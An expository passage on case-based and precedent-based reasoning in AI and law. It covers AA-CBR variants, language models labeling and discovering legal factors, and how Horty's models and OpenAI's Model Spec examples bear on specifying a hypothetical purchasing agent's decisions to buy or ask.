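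Their own version fixes this and lets users rank groups of features. Suppose one past patient exercised, ate well and was in good health, while another had an infection and was in poor health. The default outcome is poor health. For a new patient who exercises, eats well and has an infection, ordinary AA-CBR predicts good health, because the infection case lacks the exercise and diet features and so can't attack the healthy one. If a doctor ranks infection above exercise and diet, the infection case can attack the healthy one, and the prediction becomes poor health.

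Gould and colleagues tested this on patients with brain tumors, using activity data from wrist sensors and questionnaire answers. Preferring activity data raised accuracy from 72 to 78 percent. Adding stages, based on how often the disease had already progressed, raised it to 80 percent, compared with 75 percent for a decision tree given the same information. A cruder way of building in the preference lowered accuracy to 60 percent, so accuracy depends on how attack is defined as well as on the doctor's knowledge.

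AA-CBR had an average precision of 0.24 and recall of 0.50 on mushrooms, although the result model fitted them almost perfectly. In *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, Gould and Toni (2025) gave each mushroom one yes-or-no feature for every possible value, such as each cap color. Every mushroom then has about the same number of features, so one mushroom's features almost never include all of another's. This makes nearly all past cases irrelevant, so AA-CBR probably returned the default each time. A classifier that always gives the same answer would get these scores.

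Gould and Toni's version learns how strongly each case attacks cases with other labels and supports those with the same label. It has one default for each label, to avoid favoring any, and predicts the label whose default ends up strongest. It performs as well as a simple neural network, but it compares cases by a learned weighted sum of their features, as that network does, so the weights may explain more of the improvement than the debate does. Training is also unreliable. On the tumor grades, it succeeded from only 11 percent of the starting points that Gould and Toni tried, and the scores are the best they observed.

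Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni (2025), in *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, add supports without learned weights, so that every past case has some path to the default. In their example, the default is an unhealthy diet, and four past patients had these features:

- fruit: healthy
- fruit, too many calories: unhealthy
- fruit, too many calories, plenty of water: healthy
- fruit, too many calories, fatty food: unhealthy

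A new patient has all four features. Ordinary AA-CBR predicts a healthy diet, and the fourth patient has no effect because the second is closer to the first and blocks the fourth's attack on it. When supports are added, the fourth patient supports the second. This support counts as an attack on the first, and the prediction becomes unhealthy. Gould and colleagues prefer this answer because more of the evidence favors it. But the past patients are split two against two, so there is a majority only if the default is counted as evidence.

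AA-CBR needs another program to find the features in images. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to identify the shapes, sizes, colors and materials of objects in computer-generated scenes, and gave the results to a chain of AA-CBR models. The system classified 75.1 percent of test images correctly with three classes and 62.9 percent with six. ResNet18, a standard image network, classified 48.7 and 29.4 percent correctly, while NS-CL, a system that combines neural networks with symbolic descriptions of objects, reached 82.4 and 91.3 percent.

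The training images contained misleading patterns. In one class, for example, all the large cubes were gray, although color was irrelevant to the class. With three classes, NS-CL's accuracy fell from 98.9 percent on images with the same patterns to 82.4 percent on images without them. The AA-CBR system's accuracy fell by only half a point, so it seems to have relied less on the misleading colors, though it was still less accurate than NS-CL.

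### Reading the debate

A user can follow an AA-CBR prediction as a debate, in which a past case challenges the default and a more specific case answers it. On the reoffending data, Paulino-Passos and Toni's frameworks had an average of 12.6 cases in the ordinary version and 8.2 in the cumulative one, compared with 143 nodes in the decision trees. But the explanation of a single prediction was about as long in the cumulative version (6.1 nodes) as the path through a decision tree (6.2), and longer in the ordinary version (11.9). These figures measure only size, and Paulino-Passos and Toni didn't test whether people understood the debates.

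The frameworks are small because the decision tree reduced 6,172 people to a few combinations of answers. A "case" in a framework can therefore stand for hundreds of people, some of whom had the opposite outcome. Without such a reduction, every training example becomes an argument. De Olim Gaul and colleagues warn that people find large frameworks hard to interpret, and that in the worst case the time to build one grows with the cube of the number of cases. They group similar images and use the center of each group as a case, but their largest model still used more than 900 centers. The centers are also averages, so a user who wants to check the precedent behind a prediction may find that no such image exists.

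The default also becomes harder to interpret. De Olim Gaul and colleagues choose it for each model in the chain by searching for the settings that work best. That is sensible for sorting pictures of cubes, but if a bank rejects a credit card applicant because no past case is relevant, the default's accuracy doesn't explain why the bank should presume against them.

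## From text to factors: who decides which factors a case contains

All the models described so far start from cases that someone has already coded as factors. But a new dispute reaches a court as testimony, contracts and emails, and a precedent is many pages of prose. Much of the legal judgment therefore happens before a model is applied. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, describe applying rules to facts and evaluating evidence as "a series of complex legal choices".

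To code a case, someone must choose the list of possible factors, decide which of them the case contains, and decide what it means when one is absent. With CATO's list, for example, an analyst might have to decide whether a "staff only" sign counts as a security measure, and what to conclude if the file doesn't mention security.

Deciding whether a factor is present, called factor ascription, often raises questions of evidence as well as classification. To find deception, a court has to establish what the defendant said and then decide whether it was deceptive. Linna and Linna point out that training a language model on legal texts doesn't help it determine whether someone was in a certain place at a certain time. *Fact construction as a missing layer in legal AI* adds that an account of the facts that omits people, dates or transactions may distort even a capable model's legal analysis.

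### Choosing the list

The drug-stop opinions show that the factors found in a case depend heavily on the list used. In *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues present 19 factors that legal experts chose based on litigation experience and hundreds of opinions. A year later the list had 18, because the researchers had merged the physical appearance of nervousness with nervous behavior.

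Like the broad factor for a vehicle's contents, a merged factor can make precedents contradict each other. Suppose one court found suspicion when the only factor was that the driver's hands shook, and another found none when the only factor was that the driver talked too much. These decisions conflict only if the list merges the two behaviors into one factor.

Both lists include the driver's refusal to consent to a search. American law forbids treating a refusal as a sign that drugs are present, but Gray and colleagues found that refusals appeared often in cases where the court found suspicion and rarely where it didn't. If we list "refused consent" as a factor for the police, a fortiori reasoning gives it legal weight. If a court found suspicion where a driver was nervous and refused, that precedent would then apply to the next nervous driver who refuses, but not to one who consents.

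### When a factor is absent

The absence of a factor can be neutral, or it can help the other side. Prakken compares these two readings by "completing" the cases. If absence is meant to count, every case that lacks a factor gets the factor's negation as a new factor for the other side. For instance, a case without security measures gets the defendant factor "no security measures".

Completing the cases never changes which outcomes the result model forces. Before completion, a precedent for the plaintiff applies only if the new case has every plaintiff factor that the precedent had. Completion adds the condition that any plaintiff factor missing from the new case was also missing from the precedent, which is the same requirement. For example, if the earlier plaintiff took security measures and the new one did not, the precedent already failed to apply before completion added "no security measures"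 to the new case. The same holds for the defendant's factors.

In the reason model, completion can change whether a precedent forces an outcome. As the comparison of Horty's two models showed, c1 no longer forces a win for a deceived plaintiff who took no security measures once the absence of those measures counts for the defendant. Prakken proves that completion can free a court from a forced outcome but can't force a new one, because any precedent that applies with the negated factors also applies without them.

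A missing factor can also be ambiguous. If "disclosed" is missing, the plaintiff may have told no outsiders, or there may be no information about whether the plaintiff did. The difference doesn't matter in the result model, but it can decide the case in the reason model. Courts deal with missing evidence through rules on the burden of proof, so a program that treats missing information as proof that there was no disclosure may decide the point against the wrong party.

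Horty proposes deciding factor by factor whether a factor's absence counts, drawing on a list that Aleven made for CATO. Rissland and Ashley are stricter and would add a negated factor only if a judge in some case had said that the factor's absence favors the other side.

### Finding factors in text

In *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley say that the cost of coding cases by hand has slowed the spread of programs that reason from precedents. Their program SMILE learned to classify legal text by the factors it describes. In *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009) combined SMILE with IBP, which predicts the outcomes of trade secret cases issue by issue. SMILE read case summaries written by law students and passed the factors to IBP. According to Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon,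 in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, accuracy was over 90 percent with hand-coded factors but below 70 percent with factors assigned automatically.

People don't fully agree on the factors either. For the drug-stop data, six law students and a recent graduate coded 211 opinions after 10 to 15 hours of training, with at least two people reading each opinion. Gray and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Mean kappa was 0.57, rising from 0.54 in the first hundred opinions to 0.60 in the second. A legal professional then made the final decision on disputed sentences.

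Gray and colleagues used the results to train RoBERTa, an early language model. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false labels, it scored 0.90 for a nervous appearance and 0.67 for furtive movements. It scored 0 for expensive vehicles, which appeared only three times in the test data. In one run, the model missed a sentence that described an "excessively nervous" driver. Courts use very similar words to say that even law-abiding people get nervous around the police, and the annotators rightly left such remarks unlabeled.

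In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 almost the same written guidelines as the human annotators. The table compares each set of labels with a legal expert's. The overlap is the number of factors that appear in both sets of labels for an opinion, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

| Who labeled the opinions | Overlap with the expert |
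|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.63 |
| Law students alone | 0.73 |
| Law students correcting GPT-3.5 | 0.73 |
| Law students correcting GPT-4 | 0.79 |

GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 80 percent of the sentences, which is less impressive than it sounds because about 90 percent of them contain no factor. The gain from GPT-4's suggestions may be due to chance, since only two students took part and they read different opinions with and without them.

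Even with an overlap of 0.79, annotation errors can change which results the precedents force. Suppose a court found suspicion from three factors, and the annotator misses one. The precedent then seems to show that the other two were enough, so it forces a finding of suspicion in cases that the court's actual decision doesn't cover.

Not every disagreement is a mistake, however, because some sentences have more than one defensible label. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical legal analysis simplified*, found that about 90 percent of GPT-4's labels were comparable to those of a reasonable annotator.

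These figures probably understate how hard it is to identify factors in a new dispute, where no court has yet written an analysis. The drug-stop annotators relied on the court's analysis, in which the judge had already identified the important facts. Mumford and colleagues had 27 law students code decisions on the right to a fair trial from the part of each judgment where the court applies the law. Agreement was 0.57 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for larger groups. When students in a second study predicted the outcome from the facts alone, kappa was about 0.25. The two tasks differ, so the court's analysis may not explain the whole gap.

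Newer language models label short, simple passages almost exactly as people do. In their 2026 study, Zhang and Ashley had Tencent's Hy3 write passages of two to four sentences, each meant to express one of CATO's 26 factors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled them independently, and Claude Haiku 4.5 settled disagreements. Human labels matched the models' labels on 217 of 220 passages checked with the models' labels hidden. But the study kept only passages whose intended factor the models confirmed, which removed many ambiguous ones, and it did not use real opinions.

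Zhang and Ashley also looked for the factors inside three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. A simple classifier could detect all 26 factors almost perfectly from each model's internal activity. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result doesn't show that the models represent the legal distinction rather than its usual wording. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single signal for "the product could be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "the defendant reverse-engineered it", which CATO treats as a separate factor.

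### Discovering factors that nobody listed

In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) also tried to automate the choice of which factors to list. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 the courts' analysis from 50 drug-stop opinions, ten at a time, and asked for rough factors. The only example factor they gave the models came from trade secret law. A person who had never seen the experts' list then merged and refined the proposed factors, and the models separately did the same.

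Gray and colleagues compared the lists by labeling opinions with each one and training two standard classifiers to predict the outcomes from the labels. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance.

| List of factors | Labels by | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' list | Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
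| Experts' list | Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Proposed by models, refined by a person | Llama 3 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Proposed and refined by models | Llama 3 | 0.24 | below 0.1 |

The fully automatic list scored lowest here, but each test covered only about 35 opinions. When GPT-4o did the labeling, all the lists scored between 0.20 and 0.41, and the automatic list scored highest with one of the two classifiers. The scores are therefore weak evidence about how much human editing helps.

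Every new list of proposed factors, including the one a person had refined, contained the officer's training and experience. Courts often mention this, but it affects how far a judge believes the officer and can't count against the driver. Other proposed factors included the length of the stop, which is a separate legal issue, and the drug dog's reaction, which comes after the point when the police must already have reasonable suspicion.

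Llama also generated the candidate factor "use of disguise or deception", which Gray and colleagues traced to a passage they had not noticed before, in a Pennsylvania opinion about boxes in Christmas wrapping paper. Disguise could be a new factor or a form of suspicious luggage, which is already on the list. It may also be a detail that mattered only once, and someone would have to check other opinions to find out.

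### Distinguishing cases with a hierarchy

Language models might also reason about factors after someone has ascribed them. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, gave them pairs of invented trade secret cases, each with four of CATO's factors. There were three tasks, with 253 pairs for each:

1. List every distinction between the precedent and the new case.
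2. Using CATO's hierarchy, decide whether a party can emphasize a given distinction and whether the opponent can downplay it.
3. List all the significant distinctions, meaning those that a party can emphasize and the opponent can't downplay.

In the running example, F1 lacks the deception present in c1, but this is not a significant distinction because the bribe also supports a finding of improper means.

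The researchers tested GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Qwen3-235B, only one of which reasons step by step before answering. All completed the first task perfectly. The models that reason first scored between 65 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92 percent (GPT-5) on the second task, and between 11 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 34 percent (Qwen3) on the third. In one example, gpt-oss-120b classified the defendant's identical product as a significant distinction because it failed to account for another factor in the precedent, the use of invasive techniques, which supported the same legal issue.

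The scoring explains part of the drop, since one wrong distinction made the whole answer wrong. If a pair has four distinctions, errors are independent, and accuracy on each distinction is the same as in the second task, Qwen3 would get the full list right about 38 percent of the time, close to its actual 34 percent. Under the same assumptions, GPT-5 would reach about 72 percent, but it scored below 34, so it must also have made errors in combining the steps.

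Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the models reasoned longer when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (pieces of text) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Harder problems would produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. Qwen3 scored 79 percent on that task when it reasoned first and 30 percent when it didn't.

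A conventional program produced all the correct answers by applying the hierarchy's rules. Where such rules exist, it makes sense to use the language model to read the cases and the program to compare them.

### Leaving the precedents as text

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues' AAM-CBR is a version of AA-CBR in which only the new case has a list of factors. A language model reads the plain text of each past case and checks whether the new case's factors cover everything in it. If they do, the model identifies which of those factors the past case contains. AA-CBR then makes its prediction using only the past cases that pass this check. Nobody has to code the precedents in advance, and their owners can keep the texts private.

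The researchers tested the method on 50 sets of ten past credit card applications. A language model had written each application as a short story based on some of ten factors. For comparison, they put all the cases into a single prompt, with or without instructions on how to argue from them. The table shows how often GPT-4o's predictions matched those of AA-CBR with the correct factors. The first figure in each pair is for a default outcome of rejection, and the second is for a default of approval.

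| Factors in the new case | Chance that a past case is relevant | Best single prompt | AAM-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.25% | 64%, 60% | 24%, 46% |
| 8 | 25% | 52%, 62% | 74%, 66% |
| 10 | 100% | 28%, 80% | 98%, 96% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite showed a similar pattern. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. But reading the past cases also becomes easier. When the new case has all ten factors, it covers every past case, so the answer to the first question is always yes. With six factors, the answer is yes for only one past case in 16, and the models said yes too often.

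These false positives are harmful because the method discards any factor that the new case lacks. If a bank approved a past applicant because of large savings, and the new applicant has none, the past case will look like an approval without savings. The models also made mistakes with relevant cases, finding the correct factors only about 80 percent of the time.

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But more accurate reading would not settle which factors a case contains when two careful lawyers would choose different ones.

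### How coding can steer a result

The precedents c1 and c2 do not force a result in F1, which contains bribery, security measures, reverse-engineerability and disclosure. Suppose the plaintiff's lawyer argues that the bribed employee deceived the plaintiff on the defendant's behalf, and that reverse engineering would be too expensive for the reverse-engineerability factor to apply. If the analyst accepts both arguments, the case contains deception, bribery, security measures and disclosure, and c1 forces a win for the plaintiff.

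The defendant's lawyer argues that the security measures were too weak to count, and that information anyone can get by taking the product apart counts as obtainable elsewhere. If the analyst accepts this instead, the case contains bribery and three defendant factors, and c2 forces a win for the defendant. Both codings are consistent with the precedents, so checking for contradictions would not expose a biased analyst, and the result would appear to be forced by the precedents.

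Several precautions make this harder. An analyst can record the sentence that supports each factor, as the drug-stop annotators did, so the other side can challenge it. Someone who doesn't know the outcome can code the precedents, although this is difficult when the only source is an opinion written to justify that outcome. Coders can also distinguish a finding that something did not happen from silence about it, as the students who worked for Mumford and colleagues did by entering "y", "n" or nothing.

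If the parties still disagree, we can test whether their disagreement matters. With *k* disputed factors, the new case has 2ᵏ possible codings, but a fortiori reasoning lets us check only one for each side. To find out whether the plaintiff must win, we leave out every disputed plaintiff factor and include every disputed defendant factor. If the precedents force a win for the plaintiff under that coding, they do so under all the others. In F1, this test fails for the plaintiff and the reverse test fails for the defendant, so a court has to settle the disputed factors first.

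The test covers only factors already on the list. A party who thinks the list omits something important has to argue for a new factor, and someone must then reread the precedents to see which contained it.

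## A purchasing agent: what a set of behavior examples commits an AI system to

Suppose a company is building an AI agent that shops online for its users. The agent must often choose between buying immediately and asking the user first, and the developers specify this choice with worked examples instead of a complete rule. This case is small enough that we can count everything Horty's result and reason models imply about it. The developers use six factors.

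| Favors proceeding | Favors asking |
|---|---|
| General approval: the user has approved purchases of this kind | New seller: the user has never bought from this seller |
| Small amount | Different item: the item differs from the request |
| Refundable | New payment method |

They start with two examples:

- **Example 1:** general approval, small amount, refundable, new seller, different item. The agent proceeds.
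- **Example 2:** general approval, new seller, different item. The agent asks.

In the first, the user might want a blue phone case, and the agent finds a cheap, returnable black one at an unfamiliar shop. In the second, the unfamiliar shop offers a different camera from the one the user requested, at a high price and with no returns.

### Counting the forced situations

Six factors allow 64 fact situations. We can find the forced ones with Prakken's test of relevant differences.

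In the result model, Example 1 forces the agent to proceed if all three factors for proceeding are present and the payment method is not new. "New seller" and "different item" may each be present or absent, which gives four situations. Example 2 forces the agent to ask if the seller is new, the item is different, and the purchase is neither small nor refundable. General approval and a new payment method may each be present or absent, which gives another four. The two examples therefore settle eight situations and leave 56 open.

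Now suppose the developers add a reason to each example. In Example 1 the agent proceeds because the purchase is refundable, and in Example 2 it asks because the seller is new. Example 1 then applies to every refundable purchase without a new payment method. The other four factors may vary, so it covers 2⁴ = 16 situations. Example 2 applies whenever the seller is new and the purchase is neither small nor refundable. The other three factors may vary, so it covers 2³ = 8. No situation falls under both examples, because Example 1 requires a refundable purchase and Example 2 excludes refundable purchases.

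| | Proceed | Ask | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result model | 4 | 4 | 56 |
| Reason model | 16 | 8 | 40 |

The reasons triple the number of settled situations, but some of the new results are alarming. Suppose the agent finds a refundable $5,000 sofa from an unfamiliar seller. The user asked for a different sofa and has not approved any furniture purchases. Under the reason model, the agent must still buy it, because being refundable was enough to outweigh an unfamiliar seller and a different item in Example 1, and the list of factors doesn't include a high price or a lack of approval.

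The developers probably took the approval and the small amount for granted when they wrote "because it is refundable". If they give "general approval and refundable" as the reason, Example 1 covers eight situations and no longer covers the sofa. If they give all three factors, it covers only the original four situations. They could also add "large amount" and "no approval" to the list as factors in favor of asking, which would let the agent distinguish the sofa from Example 1.

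### An example that contradicts the first

A second developer adds Example 3. The purchase has general approval, is small and refundable, and is exactly what the user requested, but the seller is new, so the agent asks.

Example 3 conflicts with Example 1, even though neither earlier example has the same facts. Example 1 had the further drawback that the item was different, so the case for proceeding is stronger here, and Example 1 already forces the agent to proceed. The two examples also rank the reasons in opposite orders, with "refundable" above "new seller" in Example 1 and below it in Example 3.

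Under Horty's original definition, the three examples together would give the agent no guidance at all. Canavotto's rule, which only forbids new conflicts, gives these counts:

| | Proceed | Ask | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result model | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Reason model | 8 | 24 | 32 |

In Example 3, a new seller outweighed all three factors for proceeding, so the example applies to every situation with a new seller, which is half of the 64. Example 1 also applies in two of those situations under the result model and in eight under the reason model. Where both apply, the agent may follow either example.

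In both models, the number of open situations is lower than before the contradiction. A developer who tracked only that number would conclude that the examples had improved, although the agent now has to ask about most purchases from new sellers. Counting the clashing pairs would reveal the problem. Someone would then have to find out whether the second developer had an unrecorded fact in mind, such as bad reviews of the seller, or disagreed with the first.

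### How many examples fix a whole policy

A complete policy answers "proceed" or "ask" in each of the 64 situations. We can describe each situation with six digits, one per factor. A digit is 1 if a factor for proceeding is present or a factor for asking is absent, and 0 otherwise. If the policy respects a fortiori reasoning, changing a 0 to a 1 never changes its answer from "proceed" to "ask". Such a policy is called a monotone Boolean function, and there are 7,828,354 of them with six digits.

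Under the result model, the number of examples needed to single out one of these policies depends on the policy. "Always ask" takes one, in which the agent asks even though every factor for proceeding is present and every factor for asking is absent. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for purchases, follows this policy. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before each payment, then authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The developers of such a product need no examples about when to ask, but users have to approve every purchase, even a repeat order of coffee filters.

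It takes at least two examples to commit the agent to any policy that sometimes proceeds and sometimes asks. Two are enough for "proceed exactly when the purchase is refundable". In one, the agent buys something refundable although nothing else favors buying it and all three factors for asking are present. In the other, it asks about a nonrefundable purchase although everything else favors buying.

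A policy that weighs all six digits needs far more examples. Suppose the agent should proceed when at least four of the digits are 1. In a situation with exactly four 1s, changing any 1 to 0 would make the agent ask, so no example about another situation can force it to proceed there. Each of these 15 situations therefore needs its own example. By the same argument, so does each of the 20 situations with exactly three 1s, where changing any 0 to 1 would make the agent proceed, which brings the total to 35 examples.

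No policy needs more than 35 examples. The 64 situations can be divided into 20 chains in which each step changes one 0 to a 1. Along a chain, the answer switches from "ask" to "proceed" at most once, so only the last "ask" and the first "proceed" can need their own examples. Five of the chains contain a single situation and need at most one example each. The other 15 need at most two each, for a total of at most 35.

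For an even number of factors n, the same argument gives a maximum of

C(n, n/2) + C(n, n/2 + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 26 factors, as in CATO, the maximum is 20,058,300.

Giving reasons doesn't lower this maximum. Example 1 with the reason "refundable" has the same force as an example without a reason in which being refundable is the only factor for proceeding. Reasons let developers use realistic purchases instead of inventing ones with so few factors, but a policy that takes 35 examples without reasons still takes 35 if each example has one reason.

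### Closing the gaps

The easiest way to deal with open situations is to choose a default. Suppose the developers go back to Examples 1 and 2, with their original reasons. If the agent asks whenever no example forces it to proceed, it proceeds in 16 situations and asks in 48. If it instead proceeds whenever no example forces it to ask, it proceeds in 56 and asks in 8. The default decides 40 of the 64 situations, and the examples decide only 24. For purchases, asking is the sensible default, because an unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted purchase.

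Asking also gives the agent new information, which it can easily misread. A reply of "yes, buy it" shows that the purchase was welcome, not that the agent should have made it without asking. The reply becomes an example of proceeding without asking only if the user adds that the agent needn't ask about such purchases in future.

Dividing the decision into issues reduces the number of examples needed. It did so for trade secret law, where fewer than 150 precedents might be enough. Suppose the agent may proceed only if the user wants the purchase and a mistake would be tolerable. Two factors, general approval and a different item, bear on the first issue, and the other four bear on the second. The issues have 4 and 16 possible combinations of factors, so by the formula above, 3 + 10 = 13 examples are always enough if each one records how its issue was decided.

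Assigning factors to issues also prevents the purchase of the sofa, because being refundable has no bearing on whether the user wants it. With "general approval" as the reason on the first issue and "refundable" on the second, Example 1 forces the agent to proceed in eight situations instead of 16, and no longer does so in the eight without general approval. But a developer has to make the assignment, and it can be disputed. For example, an unfamiliar seller might matter to whether the user wants the purchase as well as to the risk.

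Developers can also choose examples that cover more situations. In the result model, an example of proceeding with p factors in favor and a factors against covers

2^((3 − p) + a)

situations. If everything is favorable, the example covers only itself. Each additional factor for asking doubles its coverage, and so does each missing factor for proceeding. The most useful examples of proceeding are therefore the most doubtful purchases that the agent should still make, and the most useful examples of asking are the most innocent ones that it should still check.

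If the developers don't know where this boundary lies, they can ask users about evenly balanced purchases, such as a small, refundable one from a new seller with a new payment method. Either answer covers eight situations, a few of which are already settled. Examples near the boundary are also riskier, because people are more likely to disagree about them and, as Example 3 shows, a mistaken one can affect half of all situations.

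A more drastic way to close the gaps is to give each factor a numerical weight. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit weigh the reasons for and against an action. The action is required if the reasons for it weigh more, forbidden if the reasons against it weigh more, and optional if they balance. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, searches for weights that reproduce the decided cases. A shorter conference version with the same title (2024) reports an accuracy of at least 95 percent under reasonable circumstances, and at least 80 percent when the training data covers only a small share of the possible cases. It also reports that noisy data made little difference.

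Weights can give an answer in nearly every situation, but the examples don't determine what the weights are. The scales give the right answer in Examples 1 and 2 if all six factors weigh 1, and also if "small amount" weighs 3 and the others weigh 1. These two sets of weights give different answers for a small purchase from a new seller with a new payment method. A prediction from weights therefore doesn't show that the examples forced the result.

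With simple scales, an agent would also have to buy anything refundable, even without approval, if nothing counted against it. Alcaraz and colleagues' model can avoid this because it includes undercutters, facts that reduce a reason's weight to zero. The developers could treat the lack of approval as an undercutter for "refundable". They would have to notice the problem first, as they would before adding a factor or dividing the decision into issues.

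### Examples in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explains that it keeps the number of examples relatively small and selects the most informative ones. Each example is a short prompt with a response, and most include both a compliant response and one that violates the Spec. The prompts are often hard ones near an important decision boundary, which is the placement the coverage formula favors.

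In one example, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response provides the plan, while the violating one first raises ethical questions about starting such a company. As a precedent, the example shows that a harmful but legal product is not enough reason to lecture the user. How far the precedent extends depends on the reason behind it. If the reason is that the business is legal, the precedent also covers a casino. If the reason is that the user didn't ask for an ethical opinion, it may not cover a user who asks whether the plan has any drawbacks. The example illustrates the Spec's principles of intellectual freedom and not being judgmental, which are broader than the reasons in Horty's model.

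One of the Spec's decision rubrics resembles the purchasing agent's list of factors. To limit side effects, a model should minimize irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises and prefer reversible approaches. It must balance these considerations against finishing the task quickly and well. The rubric doesn't rank them, so a ranking has to come from examples, further instructions or the model's own judgment.

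Other parts of the Spec work more like a legal hierarchy. Hard rules, which users and developers can't override, leave no room for distinguishing, much like precedents that courts treat as strict rules. Each instruction has an authority level, which serves the same purpose as court rank when instructions conflict. The Spec's defaults apply when the user or developer hasn't expressed a preference. Users can change some defaults, such as tone, implicitly, but must give an explicit instruction to change others, such as truthfulness. In the purchasing case, the developers might similarly require an explicit instruction before the agent stops asking about new sellers.

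OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law, because no written document can anticipate every case. OpenAI also revises the Spec, as a legislature revises its statutes. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 18 update that clarified how assistants should handle false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed guidance meant for older models. An example written under an earlier version may then need review, because its reason may refer to guidance that no longer exists.

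Written principles alone leave much open to interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the strategy used to interpret a rule can substantially change a model's behavior, even when the rule and the scenario stay the same. Examples can reduce this variation, but only in the situations they apply to.

### Proposals to build norms from cases

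Canavotto and Horty proposed using precedent to give machines norms in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). Developers can inspect norms they write by hand, but writing a large collection this way is impractical. Machine learning can acquire norms from data, but the learned norms are hard to check. Individual decisions are a possible middle way, since each one is simple to record and people can read it later.

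*Towards a generalized Reason Model* (Thölke 2024) describes the proposed system, which would collect decisions by watching people or extracting them from documents, record them in a logical form, and use the reason model to limit what the machine may do in new situations. Canavotto and Horty's two examples are a robot that looks after children and a procedure for choosing who receives a donor organ. In a talk summarized in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues), Canavotto emphasizes that many contributors can develop such norms piece by piece, in response to particular circumstances.

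For the purchasing agent, this means nobody has to foresee the $5,000 sofa. The first user who encounters it can decide the case, and that decision guides later purchases. But if the agent serves many households, it will collect conflicting decisions, a problem Thölke also expects for a robot that learns from parents in different families. Thölke adds that two outcomes are often too few. An agent choosing among three acceptable sellers needs to know which is best, but it can learn from the model only that it may buy from each.

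Work on such systems continues in AXAIS, a project led by Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis. According to WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, the project aims to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to produce the cases themselves, which they illustrate with an AI system that answers legal questions:

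1. They collected 33 "seed" questions, many from an online forum for legal advice.
2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts affect what kind of answer is appropriate.
3. A language model, GPT-4, varied the questions along these dimensions.
4. Members of the public would rate possible answers and correct the generated questions.

One seed question comes from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether children play the games and whether the advertisers collect data too. GPT-4 then wrote three versions, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company. The raters judged five kinds of response, from a content warning to a detailed answer with specific facts. Another option is to ask a follow-up question, much as the purchasing agent may ask its user.

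This method resembles HYPO's way of changing one dimension at a time, and it is well suited to finding boundaries. If people accept a detailed answer for one version and reject it for the next, the boundary lies between the two. Feng and colleagues warn that questions on which people take no firm position may make poor precedents. They are right about questions that lack important details. But if people understand the question fully and don't mind which answer the system gives, the case may be open, which would be useful to record.

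The ratings are also limited as precedents because they show which responses people find appropriate or harmful, but not why. On their own, they therefore support only the result model.

### Case Law Grounding: an experiment with precedents

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether past decisions help people and language models decide new cases as a particular community would. For each new case, their method retrieves the 15 past cases with the most similar text. A person or language model marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable, and the outcomes of the precedents determine the decision. For comparison, other participants and the same kinds of models used written guidelines instead.

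Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers for two tasks. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale, and the correct answer was the rating given either by people who had seen toxic content without being its target or by people who had also been targets. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with guidelines.

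| Community or group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus (Reddit) | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Games (Reddit) | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole (Reddit) | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic content | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Had seen it and been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |

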